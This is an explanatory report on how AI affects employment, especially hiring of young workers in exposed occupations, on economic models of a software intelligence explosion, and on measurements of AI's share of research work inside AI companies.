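AI can't displace workers until employers use it, and they have adopted it much more slowly than it has improved. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026 on the same question. But the question is yes-or-no, so it doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A firm that used AI to draft emails last year and now uses it to process all its invoices has changed a great deal, but would give the same answer.

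The share is much higher among workers, approaching 50% in surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Both figures can be right, because a count of firms gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank with thousands, and an employee may use a chatbot that her employer has never adopted.

Usage data can also show what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and separates "automative" use, which substitutes for a person's work, from "augmentative" use, which complements it. A shift towards automative use could therefore signal displacement before any jobs disappeared.

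So far, use is very uneven across occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by the share of their Claude conversations that were automative, the average occupation in the highest group accounted for 0.73% of all Claude conversations, compared with 0.05% in the lowest. The index covers only one company's users. The March 2025 release included only Claude's consumer app, while later releases also include businesses that connect their own software to Claude, so a change between releases may reflect different customers rather than different behaviour.

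Demand for freelancers can also change early, because clients can stop posting projects without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, and it doesn't show how many projects clients never posted because they used AI instead.

### From activity to output

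People can use AI heavily without producing much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Both figures could be accurate even if AI makes coding much faster. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, reviewing and everything else take as long as before. The total time falls to 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. But developers may be writing more code than they need, in which case the 180% figure exaggerates how much AI helps them.

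The smaller figure, for releases, is the better guide to displacement. With a 30% gain, a firm could produce the same number of releases with 23% fewer developer hours. The figure for coding activity would imply a 64% cut. Releases are still an imperfect measure of output, since a minor bug fix can count as much as a new product.

### Employment of young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by GPT-4's version of the β exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, then compared workers of the same age in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

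Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. About half of this widely reported gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

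Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The divergence would amount to only about 1% of the sample's workforce even if AI caused all of it. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures.

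The firms mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs and did not lose more of the young workers they already had. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than before, and the rate of these departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Fofanah's simulation produced the same kind of displacement without dismissals.

Base pay has barely diverged, although ADP's figures exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Pay may also adjust more slowly than hiring.

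The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Using the Anthropic Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the use of AI to automate work. The relationship weakened with age. Use of AI to augment work had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

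### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and critics have suggested several other explanations. To test these explanations, the team compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for each possible cause. They did this for firms with continuous records since 2018 and for a larger set with records since 2021. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

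| Adjusting for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −19 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −17 |
| Remote work | −15 | −19 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −6 |
| All three | −8 | −5 |

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. US rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. But adjusting for them hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell. The adjustment isn't perfect, since it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and that response came mostly through goods-producing industries.

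Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation, because people can do many exposed jobs from home and remote work may hurt the prospects of young workers who still need training. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same measure of remote work to their payroll analysis, and most of the gap remained. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that more exposed occupations hired a smaller share of young people.

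The two teams reached conflicting answers on whether AI exposure still matters after allowing for remote work. Differences in their data may explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior staff by job seniority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and defined junior staff by age. Neither analysis can separate the causal effects of AI and remote work.

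Adjusting for education makes the most difference, cutting the gap by half or more. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. This may be because the pandemic disrupted young people's education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, in which case the smaller estimates are better. But AI may also be replacing the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

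The data partly support both readings. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the others. Where few workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, a difference that poorer schooling for graduates can't explain.

The timing also fits poorly with AI as the only cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back roughly to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The end of a temporary boom could explain that fall, but not the further fall of about 17 points since then.

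### How payroll data compare with national figures

The pattern is much weaker in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points for the youngest workers, with a margin of error running from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point advantage for the most exposed. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points, which is far outside the survey's margin of error, so sampling noise in the survey is unlikely to explain the difference.

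The firms in ADP's data are larger than average, and a larger share of their staff works in exposed occupations. Some of the young workers missing from their payrolls may have found jobs at small new companies. The payroll study is therefore better evidence about established employers than about the whole country.

Other data lend the pattern some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker (2026), which found similar patterns by age and exposure in US government administrative records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so if hiring weakened earlier in the year, something else must have started the decline.

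Wu's finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a software developer might take a job in a shop or return to university. She wouldn't count as unemployed in either case, although the shop job may pay much less than she expected to earn. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline elsewhere, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Unemployment would probably rise late in this kind of displacement, once people who could no longer get jobs in exposed occupations couldn't find other work either.

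### Did exposure scores predict what happened?

Brookings describes several studies that compare exposure or usage with later changes in employment. The payroll study is a particularly useful test because most of the divergence came after Eloundou and colleagues published their exposure scores in 2023.

The scores had some success for young workers, whose employment grew in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth but in only about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth. The scores were better at dividing occupations into two broad groups than at ranking them. Among firms followed since 2018, employment growth compared with the least exposed fifth was 4 points higher in the second fifth, 1 point lower in the third, 15 points lower in the fourth and 18 points lower in the most exposed.

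For older workers, the same scores were barely related to employment growth. Among people aged 35 to 40, growth in the most exposed fifth differed from growth in the least exposed fifth by only 0.1 points. An occupation's score is the same whether the worker is 23 or 40, so a forecaster could not have inferred from the scores alone that the change would fall on new recruits.

The scores also correlate with changes that AI can't have caused. Highly exposed occupations boomed in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Occupations with high scores tend to be office jobs held by educated workers, and these jobs respond to pandemics and changes in working habits as well as to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for young workers with five other measures of exposure, but those measures would have the same weakness if they also give office work high scores.

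## How is an intelligence explosion modelled?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines to design better machines repeatedly, though *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that Good left the repetition implicit. His argument also omits that each new machine, although a better researcher than the last, faces harder problems because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If ideas get harder to find faster than research capacity grows, each improvement takes longer than the one before and progress fizzles out.

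*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) shows both outcomes with a toy example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double AI's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two copies of the system. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two copies need three months to write the six, and four copies then need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

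Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings now take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress explodes if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

### The Jones equation

Many recent models describe this race with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in a whole economy. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is

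dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only 52%. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

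Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = L^λ ÷ A^β.

If β is 0.5 and algorithms become four times as efficient, a team of fixed size improves them at half its previous percentage rate. A company that relies on human researchers must therefore keep hiring to maintain the same rate of improvement.

AI changes this because its labour grows as algorithms improve. The amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

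A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β).

Growth now speeds up as algorithms improve if λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take seven and a half months, and infinitely many take about fifteen. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first again takes a month, the first ten take 20 months and the next ten take almost seven years. The two paths would be hard to tell apart at first, since three doublings take 2.8 months when β is 0.5 and 3.5 months when it is 0.8.

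Progress that fizzles can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They very roughly estimate that this is similar to the current yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined. They set λ to 1, which means they assume that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten.

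The derivation also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI as well as the compute needed to train it. This has happened in at least one field, image recognition, where OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled about every 16 months and running efficiency about every 15.

Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion of *labour*, because the AI systems become more numerous but not cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by defining a doubling of software to include any gain in capability that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would.

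### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r from the work of human researchers. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If algorithms become twice as efficient every nine months while research effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the Jones equation to several fields. For the US economy between 1948 and 2014, they compared total factor productivity with the number of researchers and estimated r at about 0.25. If AI research behaved like the economy as a whole, automating it would produce a burst of progress that quickly died down.

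Their estimates for software are much higher. For the chess program Stockfish, they measured how much less computation later versions needed to play as well as earlier ones. The table gives the productivity estimate and the software estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 0.25 |
| Computer chess | Computation needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
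| Linear programming | Efficiency of finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Efficiency of checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as today's language models. The 90% range for its estimate is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion. The estimate also depends on measuring research effort by the number of people who published on both computer vision and deep learning.

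Erdil and colleagues caution that such estimates are fragile. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that the 67 yearly figures are only as informative as about three independent ones for separating λ from β. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if one already assumes that more research raises productivity. The data alone could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Erdil and colleagues also often find no measure of research effort that improves the fit to the data.

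The choice of measure matters especially in young fields. The number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, because it starts from almost nothing. Counting only the people working on chess therefore gives faster growth in effort and a lower estimate of r.

Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upwards. Training efficiency leaves out improvements that developers make to a model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it for a task or giving it tools. Eth and Davidson think that including these could double r, and that new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

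Both adjustments are guesses. The people who fine-tune models are also researchers, and if their numbers have grown faster than those of other researchers, counting their work would raise r by less than a factor of two. An r above 1 is plausible for AI software, but these data don't establish it.

The value of r must also fall to zero eventually, because a fixed set of chips can run only so many different algorithms, and one of them must be the best. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the best algorithm should be only slightly more capable than humans. They infer that an explosion is more likely if AI research is automated early, while algorithms can still be improved a lot.

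### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also had more and more computing power to experiment with, so some of the progress that all of these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would help less than these estimates of r imply.

How much less depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If an AI company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. More careful thought can replace some experiments, but at some point a researcher has to train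 a model to find out whether an idea works.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula. Research effort F depends on research computing power K and labour L:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative importance of computing power. F then replaces L in the Jones equation.

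With σ = 0.7, equal weights, and K, L and F all starting at 1, ten times as much labour multiplies research effort by only 2.4 if K stays fixed. A hundred times as much labour multiplies it by 3.7, and a thousand times as much by 4.5. Even unlimited AI labour multiplies it by only 5.

If λ is 0.6, a fivefold rise in research effort speeds up progress 2.6 times. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so if β is 0.5, progress returns to its original speed once algorithms have become seven times as efficient.

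The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 1.6 when σ is 0.4 and 512 when σ is 0.9. A forecaster who knows only that σ is below 1 therefore cannot tell whether computing power would stop progress almost at once or only after an enormous speed-up.

The condition for a strict explosion, in which efficiency goes to infinity in finite time, depends on whether σ is above, equal to or below 1. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually stand in for computing power, and λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, AI labour contributes only in proportion to its weight, so (1−γ)λ must exceed β. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, β must be below 0.3. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means ideas get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. A fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

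### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period, while researchers became more expensive. The more the companies responded by increasing computing power per employee, the higher σ should be. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that computing power and labour are good substitutes and that an explosion remains possible.

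They then changed one input to the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because researchers may need to test ideas for improving a leading model on models nearly as large. That number is the company's research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its leading models. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

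The two versions give different results because a unit of computation became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If the price of computing power was falling, they were switching to the cheaper input, as happens with substitutes. If the price of an experiment was rising faster than wages, they were paying more for something they couldn't replace with people.

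It is hard to choose between the versions. The first relies on better data. But if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed hugely. The second relies on how each company divided its computing power between research and training, which Whitfill and Wu did not know. They had one report on OpenAI's split in 2024 and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run, which is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure.

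There are also only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The results depend heavily on how an experiment is defined, and they provide little evidence about the true value of σ.

### Can AI get around the bottleneck?

One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson imagine a future in which a laptop can train a model as good as GPT-3, the 2020 language model, so every researcher can run experiments of that size. This helps if experiments stay the same size, but if leading models keep growing, researchers may no longer learn anything useful from tests on a model like GPT-3. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments, because they raise the effective computing power for research and for training by the same proportion.

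AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A company that can do this reliably can run a thousand small tests with the computing power needed for one big one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

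The same problem affects several other ideas. Eth and Davidson suggest that plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more promising experiments and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. These all help, but some of the gains are limited. If bugs waste half of all experiments, eliminating every bug doubles the number of useful experiments but can't increase it any further.

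AI companies could instead shift to research that needs little computing power, such as better prompts or better tools for existing models. Eth and Davidson even consider a move away from machine learning, towards AI systems that other AI systems design directly, without training. They argue that AI research has relied on computing power because computing power was growing much faster than the number of researchers. If AI labour were abundant and the supply of chips fixed, different methods might work better. This reply would matter most if it is right, but there is no direct evidence for it, because nobody has ever had millions of capable researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

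A related problem is that the value of better algorithms may depend on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability would stop rising once there was too little training computing power to exploit better algorithms, even if AI kept discovering them. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

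### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every new idea instantly improved the AI doing the research. But a company may spend months training a model before it is ready to use. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and argues that modellers have neglected it.

Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations are 2 times, 4 times and 16 times as capable as the one before. The first generation contains one doubling, the second two and the third four, so the average time per doubling falls from three months to one and a half and then to three-quarters of a month. If this continued, the doubling time would shrink towards zero, but capability would still be finite on every date because only four generations fit into each year. Ord shows that capability can reach infinity in a finite time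 only if the generation time itself falls towards zero, and falls fast enough.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could also shorten training runs, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Ord agrees that this could work for a time but thinks there is very likely some minimum time between generations. He thinks progress might first accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

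His argument weakens the case for an explosion in the strict sense but not the case for very rapid progress. The Jones equation with constant exponents can't represent this difference, because in that equation any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

### From equations to forecasts

The AI Futures Model uses these ideas to forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built it. Its inputs are projections of how many researchers a leading AI company will have and how much computing power it will use for training, experiments and running AI systems. The model then simulates how AI speeds up the company's research and how the resulting algorithms improve its AI.

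The simulation passes a series of milestones. The first is an *automated coder*, which can do all of the company's programming. The modellers estimate when this will happen mainly by extrapolating the trend in time horizons. A *superhuman AI researcher* can also choose and interpret the experiments, so it can replace the company's human researchers. At later milestones, AI is increasingly far ahead of the best people, first in AI research and then in almost all cognitive work. The main outputs are ranges for the dates of these milestones and for the time between them.

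Separating coding from research matters because of *research taste*, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning the right lessons from them. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much progress it gets from each. Computing power soon limits the gains from automating coding, but better taste can still speed up progress because it makes each experiment more valuable.

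Suppose that the number of experiments is stuck at its ceiling and that research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste. In the Jones equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress then accelerates only if each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency improves taste by more than 0.83%. Forecasters have much less evidence about taste than about coding, and a company may struggle to measure it even among its own staff. The forecast is therefore more speculative after the first milestone than before it.

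Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the point when AI can do all AI research. They estimate how much faster progress becomes then, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They simulate many combinations of these values and report how many years of progress at recent rates would happen in a shorter time. According to Ord, their approach can also include a mix of human and AI labour in which the AI share grows.

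The initial speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The number grows as systems get larger. Under the usual scaling rules, a hundred times more training computation produces a model that needs only ten times as much computation to run, so the chips that trained it can run ten times as many copies.

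But each copy might be slow. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that full automation would cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

With r = 1.2, λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of one month, the earlier calculation gave a thousandfold improvement in seven and a half months. At one doubling every six months, the same improvement would take five years. If software reached its limits there, the explosion would therefore have compressed five years of progress into seven and a half months. If the limit were a millionfold improvement, the explosion would compress ten years of progress into about eleven months. Both explosions would take twice as long if the first doubling took two months. In practice, r would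 probably decline before software reached its limits, so the last doublings would be slower than calculated here.

### The loop condition

These models differ in how they assume people, AI and computing power combine to produce research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this disagreement by using only elasticities. They work out the effect of making algorithms 1% more efficient while human labour and computing power stay the same.

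Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, even if the same researchers are looking for it. In the Jones equation, the elasticity for this *self-feedback* is 1−β. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of this second loop is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of algorithmic improvement to capability. Progress accelerates by itself when

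self-feedback + (algorithms to capability × capability to improvement) > 1.

If β is 0.5, the self-feedback is 0.5. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient makes AI 1% more capable, which speeds up improvement by 0.6%. The total is 0.5 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.1, so progress accelerates. This is the same result as in the example with λ = 0.6, where AI did all the work. If improvement sped up by only 0.3%, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow down unless the company added people or chips.

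Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee a total above 1, and in principle the total could pass 1 while people still did some of the work. A company could measure the elasticities without knowing the exact formula for research, although each may change as AI improves. AI adds extra loops if it also earns money that pays for more chips.

The elasticities can change when computing power is a bottleneck. Suppose again that σ = 0.7, the weights are equal and λ = 0.6, but that β is only 0.2. At first, 1% more AI labour speeds up improvement by 0.3%, and the total is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. As AI labour grows while computing power stays fixed, extra labour helps less and less. Once AI labour has grown about fivefold, the total falls below 1 and the acceleration ends.

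Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and they think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of AI development than at others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the total would only halve. Other improvements have an upper limit. If the low-level code on a company's chips already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once.

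## What do measurements of automated AI research show?

Nobody has directly measured how much a more capable AI system speeds up the research behind the next one, so forecasters rely on substitutes. General AI capability scales measure how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI's own work. Figures on coding and productivity inside AI companies are more relevant, but most come from the companies themselves.

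### Time horizons and the ECI

To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k).

P is the probability that the AI system completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. If h is four hours and k is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

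The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 50 benchmarks, few of which every model has taken. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It chooses the values that best fit the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C−D))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. We can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark if results from other models link their benchmarks. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

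| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

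Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since then, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR calls any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's view that Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. If time horizons began doubling every month, METR couldn't detect the change with its current tasks.

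The ECI has no such ceiling yet. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. The rate between GPT-5 and Astra was about 16 points a year, but a difference that small could come from the timing of the two releases. Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the choice of benchmarks, because many of the benchmarks added since then test mathematics, coding and reasoning, which the newest models are particularly good at.

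The same progress can appear as exponential growth in time horizons and linear growth on the ECI. GPT-5's time horizon was about six doublings longer than GPT-4's, and its ECI was 24 points higher, so one doubling corresponds to roughly four ECI points. The charts can't show whether underlying capability is growing linearly or exponentially, because that depends on the choice of scale.

### Why capability scales don't measure research speed

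A time horizon describes how well a model does on tasks with clear goals, usually ones a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. A model could get much better at the first kind of work without being able to take over the second.

Capability also rises when a company buys more chips. Training computation has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, though public data are scarce after 2024. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower growth in computing power would affect time horizons. In their model, computing power improves AI directly and is also used to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at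 steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to that of computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halved, a four-month doubling time for time horizons would become eight months.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its own computing power. In one case, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. But their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so it can't be used to test whether automated research could make up for a shortage of chips. The result does show how much forecasts based on time horizons may depend on continued spending.

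### AI-written code and AI-led work

The most widely reported figure from inside an AI company is the share of its code that AI writes. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

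If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before, so AI's share can rise even if people don't write less. Some of the extra code also wouldn't exist without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have had an engineer spend four years on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

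More code also needs more review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. As with the software releases that Demirer and colleagues studied, speeding up one step helps only until the next step becomes the bottleneck.

Anthropic's index of AI-led work covers more than code. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A measure with a threshold can jump like this even when AI improves gradually. For example, if "leading" a task meant doing at least 75% of it, and Claude went from being able to do 70% of each task in February to 80% in August, the share of tasks it led would rise from zero to 100%. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

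Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the gain in speed could be modest. If the work Claude leads once took 26% of staff time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, staff would get through 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

OpenAI has published figures showing that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). This measures an input to research, so a day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery.

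### Reported and measured uplift

Companies and researchers also ask people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value because of AI, though METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

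METR asked about value because speed can be misleading when AI changes what people work on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. If she would never have spent two days on it, AI has made her much faster at building dashboards but only slightly more productive.

Anthropic's staff report a larger effect. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids the dashboard problem. These people had access to a stronger model than most of METR's respondents did and probably knew better how to use it, but they also work for the company that makes it. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

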